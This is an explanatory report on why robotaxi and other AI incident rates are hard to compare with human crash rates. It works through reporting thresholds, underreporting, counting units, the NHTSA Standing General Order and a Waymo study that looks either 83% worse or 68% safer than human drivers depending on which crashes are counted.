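# Comparing AI incident rates with human baselines when reporting thresholds differ

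## What has to match before two incident rates can be compared?

An incident rate is the number of unwanted events divided by the amount of activity that could have produced them, such as crashes per million miles or wrong diagnoses per thousand scans. Regulators, insurers and researchers compare these rates to judge whether an AI system does a job more safely than people do. Usually, different observers count the AI and human incidents under different rules, so dividing incidents by activity isn't enough to make the rates comparable. The company running the AI system logs its own events, often under a legal duty to report them, while the human figures come from police files, hospital records or surveys.

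Driverless cars are the best-studied case. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at 372 collisions that Waymo's robotaxis had on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They judged 308 of these collisions too slight for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. The other 64 come to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting all 372 collisions gives roughly 7.4 per million miles, which makes the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as people.

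Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this difficulty extends beyond cars to any deployed AI system whose records began as monitoring or compliance data, because nobody designed those records for comparing systems.

### Terms

The numerator of a rate is the number of recorded events. The denominator is the exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as miles, users or tasks. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, borrows two tests for exposure measures from insurers. The measure should rise in direct proportion to the expected loss, and it should be objective and inexpensive to verify. Miles do reasonably well on both tests, but mileage is not always public. The US road safety regulator's Standing General Order,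 in force since 2021, requires named companies to report crashes involving driving automation, but not mileage. AI harm databases, which are collections of reported AI errors, incidents or harms, seldom include a denominator either.

Whether an event is counted in the numerator also depends on the reporting threshold and the capture rate. The reporting threshold is the minimum severity that a database's rules require, such as any contact or damage above $1,000. The capture rate is the share of events meeting that threshold that reach the database. If a driver dents another car's door badly enough to require a police report but drives off without filing one, the capture rate falls while the threshold stays the same.

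The human baseline is the rate at which the same event occurs when people do the same work in the same conditions. In driving, that normally means all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Using only sober, attentive drivers as the baseline would answer a different but legitimate question. Some harms, such as a mental health crisis in someone who uses a chatbot, have no human worker to compare with. For these, the comparison is with the background rate, which is the rate at which the harm occurs in a comparable population, whether or not its members use the AI system.

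Finally, the rate ratio is the AI system's rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 favours the AI system. Events per mile is a safer measure than miles per event. The *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, gives an example in which one automated fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a human 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer.

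### The identity and its two distortions

These terms fit together in one line of arithmetic:

recorded events = exposure × true event rate × share of events above the threshold × capture rate

The true event rate here covers events of every seriousness, down to the lightest touch. Dividing by exposure gives the recorded rate. Dividing the AI system's recorded rate by the human one then gives:

observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (AI share above threshold ÷ human share above threshold) × (AI capture rate ÷ human capture rate)

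The first bracket is the distortion from thresholds, and the second is the distortion from capture. An invented example shows how large they can get. Suppose people and an AI system drive equally well, each with 10 contacts per million miles. People must report only the worst 30% of their contacts, and they report half of those. The AI operator must report every contact, and does.

| | People | AI operator |
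|---|---|---|
| True contacts per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Share above the reporting threshold | 30% | 100% |
| Capture rate | 50% | 100% |
| Recorded contacts per million miles | 1.5 | 10 |

The observed rate ratio is 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7, although the true ratio is 1. The difference in thresholds inflates the ratio by a factor of about 3.3, and the difference in capture rates inflates it by a further factor of 2.

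To match the thresholds, an analyst might exclude the AI system's minor contacts and keep only the 3 per million miles that meet the human reporting rule. The ratio then falls to 2, which is still wrong because people report only half of the incidents they should. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds and underreporting as separate problems for this reason. The reasonable-person test that Teoh and colleagues applied to the robotaxis is meant to address both. Researchers count a crash as police-reportable if they judge that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and a reasonable person would leave some crashes that meet the reporting rule unreported.

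Even when two databases use the same reporting threshold, the share of events above it can differ because one side's events may really be milder. Suppose an AI system and humans have the same overall rate of contacts, but 10% of the AI system's contacts are serious, compared with 30% of the human ones. The rate ratio would be 1 for all contacts and 0.33 for serious ones, and both figures would be correct. The true ratio therefore depends on the level of seriousness, and a comparison has to state which level it uses.

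### When the distortion flatters the AI system

Differences in how often errors are recorded can favor either side, even when the reporting thresholds are the same. Suppose an AI system causes 4 harmful errors per million tasks and people cause 2. If a fifth of the AI errors and half of the human errors are recorded, the recorded rates are 0.8 and 1.0 per million. The AI system then appears 20% safer than people, although it causes harmful errors twice as often. This could easily happen where the injured person never learns that an AI system was involved, or has nobody to tell.

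Robotaxi crashes can also be underreported, despite the legal duty to report them. The US regulator reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after the company failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian, a case that Teoh and colleagues cite. Operators' written accounts can also omit details recorded elsewhere in the same report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a reasonable-person test to these accounts, then checked the results against the tick-box fields on the same forms. The model classified as not reportable 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury and 17.9% of those with a deployed airbag, because the written account never mentioned the injury or the airbag. It did the same for 46.3% of the crashes where the form named a police agency. Sorting crashes by the written accounts alone will therefore exclude some serious ones, and only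 on the AI side. Operators usually hold the fullest record of their systems' failures, as Lin and colleagues point out, and they also have an interest in the result of the comparison.

In epidemiology, *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines surveillance bias as differences in how often a condition appears that come from the way doctors detect it and not from the actual risk. Hospitals that look harder for infections find more of them. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which recorded infection rates rose with the quality of the audit. A hospital or AI operator that monitors carefully can therefore look less safe than it is.

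### What a count alone can reveal

An analyst generally cannot work out the capture rate from the database alone. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied calls to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. They prove that a count of reported incidents cannot distinguish a neighbourhood with few problems from one where people seldom call. They therefore use repeat calls. The first call establishes that a tree is down, and the rate of later calls about the same tree shows how readily people there report. They found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. This method needs several independent witnesses to each event. Repeat filings about a robotaxi crash mostly come from companies that the order obliges to file, so they carry little information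 about the crashes that nobody filed.

An analyst can sometimes put a limit on the ratio between the true AI and human incident rates without knowing what fraction of incidents is captured in either count. This requires a defensible limit on how much the two fractions differ. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to compare groups of people. It defines a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of true harms, and examines what follows if one group's ratio exceeds the average by no more than a known factor. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its share of the population would predict, and its members over-report by at most 25% relative to the average. Their true risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

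The identity also assumes that every entry in the database is real. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the fuller formula that epidemiologists use for diagnoses, in which the observed risk is:

true risk × capture rate + (1 − true risk) × false-entry rate

If both sides miss the same share of cases and false entries are very rare, the ratio of the two observed risks is nearly right, however many cases are missing. If the true risks are 2% and 1% and each side captures half its cases, the observed ratio is the correct 2 when there are no false entries, but it drops to about 1.3 when 1% of healthy people are wrongly diagnosed. When the two sides' error rates differ, Goldstein and colleagues advise against even guessing the direction of the bias. They consider it safer to assume that error rates differ unless someone has shown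 otherwise, which seems plainly right when comparing an AI operator with a police department.

### Counting units

Both numerators have to count the same kind of thing. A crash involvement is one vehicle's part in one crash, so a two-car crash makes two involvements. A robotaxi company's rate is always a rate of involvements, because the company divides the crashes its vehicles were in by the miles those vehicles drove. Human mileage includes every car on the road, so dividing the number of crashes by it counts a two-car crash once but includes the miles of both cars. The *RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon and colleagues, puts the national rate of involvements at 1.8 times the rate of crashes. Comparing a robotaxi involvement rate with a human crash rate would therefore make a fleet that drives exactly as well as people look 80% worse.

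One incident can also produce several reports. The Standing General Order data that Teoh and colleagues started from held 1,692 records of 977 incidents. Companies file updates, and two companies may each have to report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Jang started from a later, larger release of 3,773 filings, removed 437 rows that repeated a report already on file, and then merged another 363 that described a crash already in the data. But merging reports can hide separate involvements. Cruise cars sideswiped each other twice in spring 2023, and each of those incidents contains two involvements.

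### Operating conditions

Even if every incident is counted, comparing two rates is misleading when the AI and the humans work in different places. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 5 on city streets, and split their miles evenly, for an average of 3. An AI fleet that drives only in the city, exactly as well as people do there, will have 5. Its rate ratio against the overall human average is 1.7. A fair comparison would use only human city driving, or calculate how many crashes people would have had if they had driven the fleet's mix of miles.

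The baseline also has to match where within a county the fleet drives. *Building Scientific Consensus*, by Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, describes an automated fleet in San Francisco that began in districts where the human crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet shifted towards denser districts, and the expected human crash rate on its routes rose to more than 30% above the county average. A single county-wide baseline would have been too lenient at first and too strict later.

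For other AI systems, it is harder to decide what counts as the same conditions. The equivalent of road type might be the difficulty of the question or how ill the patient is, but few operators record these in a form that could be matched with human work.

### Confidence intervals

Serious events are rare, and small counts fluctuate by chance. If Waymo's cars drove the same 50 million miles again with nothing changed, they would probably not have exactly 64 police-reportable crashes again, but might have 57 or 70. For rare, independent events, the typical swing is about the square root of the count, here 8, and roughly 95% of repeats would fall within twice that on either side. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the unknown true rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 studies over many repeats. For the 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues give a rate ratio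 of 0.32 with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

In Austin the same cars had 2 such crashes in 555,000 miles, a rate 3% above the human one. By a standard calculation, a count of 2 is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7.2 crashes over that many miles. Waymo's true rate in Austin could therefore have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the 3% difference doesn't show which rate is higher.

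A count of zero needs the same care. The robotaxis had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate they would have had about 1.1 on average, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If each side in the invented example drove 100 million miles, the record would contain 1,000 contacts for the AI system and 150 for people. The 95% interval around the observed ratio of 6.7 would run from about 5.6 to 7.9, well above the true ratio of 1. More miles would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 1.

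## Which crashes get into the official databases?

Official sources of US crash data differ in who reports, how minor a crash they cover, whether mileage is available, and what they are for.

| Source | Who reports | Least serious crash covered | Mileage data | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State police reports | Police | Damage of $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas (2021–2024) | Federal estimates by urban area and road type | Crash investigation and state statistics |
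| Crash Report Sampling System | Police, whose reports the regulator samples | Depends on the state | Separate national estimates | National statistics |
| California's form for automated vehicles | Companies testing them | Damage of any amount | Companies file autonomous miles with the state | Oversight of testing |
| Standing General Order, automated driving | Named companies | Any damage until June 2025, then mostly damage above $1,000 | None | Finding safety defects |
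| Standing General Order, driver assistance | Named companies | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | None | Finding safety defects |

In *Comparability of Automated Vehicle Crash Databases*, Goodall (2023) reviewed the widely cited databases for automated and human-driven cars. He concluded that because their assumptions and inclusion criteria differ, their crash rates may be comparable only after extensive filtering and normalising, if at all. Teoh and colleagues later did the filtering by reading every company account themselves, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

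### Police reports

Each state sets its own threshold for police reports. In 2024, a crash with $500 of damage was reportable in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles. This matters for robotaxis because Waymo drove more than half of its 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues used one reasonable-person test everywhere and did not adjust for Arizona's lower threshold, though they ran a sensitivity analysis on it. If the lower threshold leads people in Arizona to report less severe crashes, the Phoenix comparison makes Waymo look somewhat safer than it should.

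Thresholds can't explain all the variation between cities. Human drivers around Los Angeles had 4.01 police-reported crashes per million miles and those around San Francisco had 2.40, under the same $1,000 reporting threshold. Traffic and roads differ between the two areas, and reporting practice can also vary between jurisdictions within a state.

Human mileage is also an estimate, and it can change sharply from one year to the next. The Federal Highway Administration's estimate for the San Francisco area, excluding freeways, rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while police-reported crashes there fell by 4%, so the human crash rate dropped by a quarter. In Phoenix, the estimated mileage fell by 18%, and the crash rate rose by 22% although the number of crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. They found that it made no substantive difference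 to their overall results, but it could distort a comparison based on a single city in a single year.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, draws its Crash Report Sampling System from police reports across the country. Using this national sample saves researchers from collecting data state by state, but its reporting threshold still varies by state. Researchers can't narrow the sample to one state or city, so it can't provide a San Francisco baseline. It also lags behind the robotaxi data. When Jang compared it with company filings that ran to August 2026, the sample ended in 2024, and 1,622 of the 2,450 automated-vehicle incidents fell outside the years it covered.

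### California's form

Since 2014 California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report any crash that causes an injury, a death or property damage of any amount. Companies also had to report the distance their cars drove in autonomous mode, so researchers could calculate crash rates.

The low threshold affects which kinds of crashes appear in the records. In 73% of California's recorded crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle struck the automated one from behind, according to *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021). Many people would not report a light bump at a traffic signal, so police data are a poor guide to how often human drivers are struck from behind. Goodall instead used naturalistic data, which come from ordinary drivers in cars fitted with recording equipment.

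### How the Standing General Order works

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A company that fails to report fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

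The duty to report starts with a crash, which NHTSA defines as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle counts as involved even without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between two other cars. NHTSA kept the definition broad to limit the judgement calls companies have to make. Human drivers probably rarely report a collision behind them that their own braking may have caused.

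The automation must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch it on counts, even if the system did not engage. At 30 miles an hour a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a human may have driven some distance before the impact. Teoh and colleagues excluded 107 of their 977 incidents because the automated system was not driving. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA defended the window as a way to catch crashes that happen during a handover or when a driver is confused about who is in control.

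A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, which means information from any source in any form, including a signal from the car, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company has to file even if it has not verified the claim. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh and has declined to add a verification step, which would slow them down. As a result, some entries aren't real crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 76 of these among their 977 incidents, including cars that had run over small debris and at least one that a parking gate arm had hit.

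The seriousness of the crash sets the deadline. Under the order's Request 1, companies have five days to report a crash in which:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an airbag deployed in any vehicle;
- a tow truck removed any vehicle, if the company's own vehicle had an automated driving system.

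Request 2 covers less serious crashes of automated vehicles, and reports are due by the middle of the following month. Request 3 covers updates to earlier five-day reports.

The towing criterion includes milder crashes than one might expect. Jang counted 791 incidents in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's was. Automated vehicles are usually stationary when someone else hits them, so if towing depended on damage alone, the other party's vehicle should be towed more often. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever the damage. A knocked sensor can be enough to stop a car from driving itself.

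### Driver-assistance systems

The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, meaning systems that steer and control speed together while a human driver stays fully engaged. Makers of these systems report only under Request 1, and since June 2025 they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports criticised the towing change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* and argued that the department should be strengthening the programme instead of scaling back its requirements.

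Underreporting is a bigger problem here than with robotaxis because most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and many can't record or transmit much about a crash. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's download page for the filings, warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts the company. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data will therefore capture a larger share of its crashes than one that depends on hearing from customers.

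NHTSA's forecasts show that raw crash counts reveal little about risk. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from 67 companies with automated driving systems and 3,704 reports a year from 43 makers of driver-assistance systems. Level 2 driver-assistance systems are in millions of cars, far more than there are robotaxis, but operators of automated systems monitor their fleets closely and have to report minor damage.

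### The change of June 2025

Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), companies had to report every crash of an engaged automated driving system on a public road, with no minimum amount of damage. The 2025 amendment added a $1,000 threshold that applies only in some circumstances. The table covers slight crashes, which have expected damage of $1,000 or less and none of the features that trigger a five-day report.

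| Slight crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the automated one | Report | No report |
| The automated vehicle hits another vehicle or an object | Report | Report |
| The automated vehicle is the only vehicle involved | Report | Report |
| The automated vehicle contributes to a collision between others without touching them | Report | No report |

NHTSA designed the exemption to remove the many incidents in which someone bumped into a stationary automated car, because it reasoned that such reports seldom lead to an investigation. That makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but the exemption can also lower the count of reported crashes without any change in how the cars drive.

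The crashes that Teoh and colleagues classified suggest how large the effect could be. Their 736 crashes, from 2021 to 2024, involved several companies and included cars with a human supervisor. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of them, or 9%. They judged 577 of the 736 too slight for a reasonable person to report to the police, and in 528 of those the automated vehicle was not the striking vehicle. If all 528 had been exempt under the new rule, the count would have fallen by 72%, to 208, and the automated vehicle would have been the striking vehicle in 33% of the remaining crashes. The fleets would seem to have become much safer judging by the count, while their share of the blame would seem to have more than tripled.

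The real effect must be smaller than this. Some of the 528 involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or no other vehicle, and would still need a report. Others may have passed $1,000 because of damage to the automated car's own equipment. Robotaxis have expensive, exposed sensors, so a touch that would only scratch an ordinary car can cost far more to repair. The order's $1,000 threshold and California's $1,000 threshold for human drivers therefore don't cover the same crashes.

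The exemption also discards some information about fault, because the vehicle that strikes isn't always the one that caused the crash. Teoh and colleagues considered 53 rear-end crashes at least possibly serious enough for a police report. The automated vehicle ran into the other car in only 3 of them, but they thought it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 7. A car that brakes hard for no good reason can cause another car to hit it. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute even when the automated car is stationary, and it relies on more severe crashes, public complaints and news reports to find such cases. Those sources may be enough to find a defect, but they won't show how common the minor cases are.

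Other changes took effect on the same day. Companies previously had to report any crash that "involved" a vulnerable road user, even if, for example, a cyclist had only influenced what a driver did. Now a vehicle must have struck the person. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they hold different information. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the duplicates had provided little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Dropping them makes the data cleaner, but it's another reason raw filings from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

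NHTSA keeps the old and new files separate. Someone who wanted one continuous series could try applying the new rule to the old filings, but would have to work out from each account whether the damage had passed $1,000, and in many accounts the only description is "minor damage". Tracking deaths, hospital trips and airbag deployments would be safer because the criteria for those stayed the same, but it would leave far fewer crashes to count. Every comparison with human drivers in Jang's study uses crashes from 2021 to 2024, before the change, so the problem doesn't affect them.

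In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA said it was leaving the 30-second window unchanged partly because a change would make trends harder to compare across versions. That objection applies at least as strongly to the damage threshold it had introduced a year earlier.

### What NHTSA thinks the data are for

In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects that works by collecting and reviewing individual crash reports. The agency says the order is not currently designed to support normalised, "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It argues that collecting total mileage would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage if an investigation needs it.

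This position is coherent because an investigator looking for a faulty braking system needs to hear about odd crashes quickly, and a few dozen irrelevant reports do little harm. A single crash can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate. Lin and colleagues have doubts about using such records for comparison, but they also consider the order valuable for surveillance.

The argument that reporting mileage would be a burden is weaker for robotaxi operators than for carmakers. Waymo already publishes its driverless miles, and any company running its own fleet presumably knows how far its cars have gone. A maker of driver-assistance systems would have to find out how far millions of private owners drove with the system switched on, and many of those cars may not transmit that information. NHTSA could require mileage from robotaxi operators alone, as it already sets stricter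 crash-reporting rules for them.

### What the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded research group behind the study by Teoh and colleagues, had written to NHTSA a month earlier, in April, to request standardised monthly mileage by location for every fleet (IIHS, 2026). More broadly, it wanted researchers to be able to download the latest data, run a program and get usable results, which it considered impossible with the current files. Its researchers had excluded 25% of the unique incidents because they were not on a public road, involved manual driving or were not crashes. They then excluded 78% of the rest as too minor.

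Several of IIHS's proposals would make it easier to match the human threshold. IIHS wanted each record to show whether the company had filed it under Request 1 or Request 2, since Request 1 is closer to what police reports cover. It also wanted standard codes for types of damage, so an analyst could tell a scratched bumper from a broken windscreen. For injuries, it proposed KABCO, the scale US police use, which runs from K for a death to O for no apparent injury. The order's categories look similar, but IIHS could not tell whether companies apply them the same way.

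To deal with duplicates, IIHS asked NHTSA to keep one up-to-date record per crash, or at least to mark the main one. This may now be the least urgent request, because Jang, using a later release, found that NHTSA's own incident identifier already linked most of the filings that different companies had made about the same crash. Only five more pairs, among 2,668 incidents, needed merging by hand. Redactions are harder to work around. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account as confidential business information, and some have redacted all of it. IIHS asked NHTSA to forbid this.

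IIHS also wanted the form to record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and to separate remote driving from remote advice. Companies have coded driverless cars differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so an analyst who counts only crashes marked "none" would leave out Cruise entirely. When Jang selected those crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of the 456 belonged to Waymo. Adding the remote category brought the total to 576, of which 121 belonged to companies other than Waymo.

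IIHS argued that its changes would not necessarily create more work overall, because the burden depends on the number of reports as well as their length. Companies would file far fewer reports if they included only the kinds of crashes that human drivers report to the police, and a short form could cover less serious crashes that might still indicate a defect. After considering the comments, NHTSA left the order unchanged, saying that many of the proposed changes would add to the burden or require a costly overhaul. It agreed to consider ways of presenting the data that would help the public review it. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give IIHS another chance to make its case.

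## How can one robotaxi fleet look both more and less dangerous than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars look either 83% more dangerous than human drivers or 68% safer, depending on which of their crashes an analyst counts. Both figures are based on numbers in the study by Teoh and colleagues, but only the second is their finding.

### From company filings to comparable crashes

The researchers began with the Standing General Order filings for July 2021 to December 2024.

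| Stage | Number left | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,692 | |
| Separate incidents | 977 | Updates and duplicate filings |
| Public-road crashes with the automation engaged | 736 | 239 incidents that didn't qualify, and 2 with too little description to judge |
| Crashes that were, or may have been, police-reportable | 159 | 577 slighter crashes |
| Waymo crashes in driverless operation | 64 | 70 crashes of other companies and 25 of supervised Waymo cars |

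Some of the 239 incidents failed more than one condition. In 88 of them, the car was off public roads, for example in a parking garage or a hotel driveway. If a human supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent collision, the researchers still counted the automation as driving. Otherwise, a last-second takeover would have excluded a crash that the automation had led up to.

The final step was necessary because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers thought 35% of Cruise's crashes and 18% of Waymo's were at least possibly police-reportable, but these shares don't show which company crashed more often per mile. A company could have a high share of serious crashes because it had few minor ones. The 68% figure therefore applies only to Waymo.

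### The reasonable-person test

In a 2017 study of Google's self-driving cars, which later became Waymo's, Teoh and Kidd assessed whether each crash met the legal threshold for a police report. That test did not account for underreporting, so it probably counted too many crashes on Google's side. The reasonable-person test in the new study also required the coders to judge each incident "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles", so they had to ignore the cost of a broken sensor and any extra temptation to call the police because the other car belonged to a well-known company.

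They considered the type of impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the injuries. They treated any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, and judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. All three authors coded the crashes as yes, maybe or no. An answer stood if two of them agreed, and they settled three-way disagreements by discussion.

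They answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raised Waymo's count of driverless crashes from 25 to 64.

The share of crashes that the coders considered possibly reportable rose with seriousness, as it should. It was 14% when the automated car was stationary and 55% when it was travelling at 45 miles an hour or more. By crash type, it was 7% for backing crashes, 72% for side-on collisions at right angles and 83% for head-on collisions, of which there were only six.

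The researchers also checked whether the federal records mentioned police involvement, such as an agency investigating. The records did so for 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. Teoh and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their coding was consistent. Their suggestion that the true level of police reporting may be lower than their estimate is harder to accept. Sixteen percent of the 577 "no" crashes is about 92, and adding the "maybe" and "yes" crashes whose records mention police brings the total to about 180, more than the 159 they counted as reportable.

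However, police involvement may not mean the same thing for a robotaxi as for an ordinary car. The San Francisco Police Department's standing order *DGO9.02 "Vehicle Crashes"* does not require officers to report most crashes that cause only property damage, but it does require them to document every crash of an autonomous vehicle, whether or not anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) circulated the revised order in December of that year, so the rule could have affected many of the 2024 crashes. A light bump involving a robotaxi could have led to a police report when the same bump between two ordinary cars would not. San Francisco accounts for 442 of the 736 crashes, so some of the 92 "no" answers may be right despite police involvement.

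### The reversal

Waymo's cars had 372 crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 7.45 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The first rate is 1.83 times the second, which is where the 83% comes from. Teoh and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is invalid because the two crash counts have different reporting thresholds.

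Counting only the 64 crashes that were at least possibly police-reportable lowers the rate to 1.28 per million miles and the ratio to 0.32. The mileage and the human rate stay the same, so the whole change comes from leaving out the other 308 crashes.

Waymo had warned against the first kind of comparison in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The paper covers events as minor as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and it calls measuring such data against police-reported collisions "not an apt comparison".

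The valid comparison also gives some idea of the types of crash in which Waymo's cars do better. In two-vehicle crashes, they rear-ended the other vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. This estimate is based on only 2 Waymo crashes, but the upper end of the confidence interval is still 63% below the human rate. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the interval extends from 65% lower to 3% higher. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only 3, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

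The rate at which other vehicles hit automated ones from behind is especially sensitive to the reporting threshold. In his 2021 study of California's test fleets, Goodall counted such crashes of any severity and found 17.2 per million autonomous miles, compared with a human rate of 3.6 in his naturalistic data. The human rate rose to 7.6 when he included only business and industrial areas, and the rate for Waymo's test cars in Mountain View was 10.4. Those cars had human supervisors and older software, so Goodall's figures and the newer ones can both be right. Automated cars may also be hit from behind more often in light bumps but less often in serious crashes.

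### Why the advantage varies by city

The human side of the comparison has reporting problems of its own, which become visible when the four urban areas are separated.

| | Waymo, all police-reportable | Human, all police-reported | Difference | Waymo, injury | Human, injury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
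| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0 | 1.42 | No Waymo injury crashes |

All rates are crash involvements per million miles, excluding freeways. Austin has too few miles to say much.

Human drivers in Phoenix had nearly twice as many police-reported crashes per mile as those in San Francisco but almost the same rate of injury crashes, so the difference is in crashes that hurt nobody. About 29% of the police-reported crashes in Phoenix involved an injury, compared with 53% in San Francisco.

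A likely explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the study, is that minor crashes in San Francisco seldom reach police files. Olea (2023), the city's traffic engineer, writes in *2017-2022 San Francisco Traffic Crashes Report* that damage-only collisions mostly produce no official report because police resources are limited. In 2022 the city had about 6,700 emergency calls about traffic crashes but only 2,787 reported injury crashes. Officers who arrive at a damage-only crash tell the drivers that the department doesn't investigate or report such crashes, although they should write a report if someone insists. A marked-up draft by the San Francisco Police Department (2023) shows that the order already contained this exemption before it was revised. Arizona's $300 damage threshold probably widens the gap by bringing more minor crashes into that state's records.

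Waymo's record supports this explanation. The same three people judged its crashes in every city, so local police practice had less influence on its figures. Waymo's crash rate was 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but it should have been lower if San Francisco's streets actually produced half as many reportable crashes. With only 25 and 31 crashes in the two cities, the difference could be due to chance, but a true rate half that of Phoenix would be very unlikely to produce it.

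If the inference is right, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, because the human rate leaves out damage-only crashes that the coders would have counted for Waymo. But the department's policy can't be the whole explanation, because the human baseline covers the entire urban area, including Oakland, where San Francisco's police don't operate. Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city, so the two rates also come from driving on different streets.

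Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is similar in both cities, but the figures are based on only 7 Waymo crashes in Phoenix and 5 in San Francisco. By a standard calculation, the true reduction in San Francisco could be between about 43% and 92%. Many of Waymo's cars were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

These differences affect the overall figure only slightly. Waymo drove over half its miles in Phoenix and a tenth in Los Angeles, while the human total includes nearly as many miles from Los Angeles as from Phoenix. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 3.84 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower instead of 68%.

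### How wrong could the coding be?

The three coders relied on accounts written by the companies whose cars had crashed. Many of the accounts give few details, and nearly all are partly redacted. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the subjective coding is perhaps the study's main limitation.

Goodall ran into the same difficulty in 2021. He started grading California's crashes by severity but gave up because the grades depended too much on his assumptions. The price of a sensor could change the grade of a minor crash, and a complaint of neck pain the next day could move a crash with no damage into the most serious category.

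Jang's language model partly replicates the coders' results. It rated 26.8% of roughly the same crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the coders' 21.6%. The share of crashes with a named police agency also rose in the same order, from 13% of "no" crashes to 24% of "maybe" and 50% of "yes".

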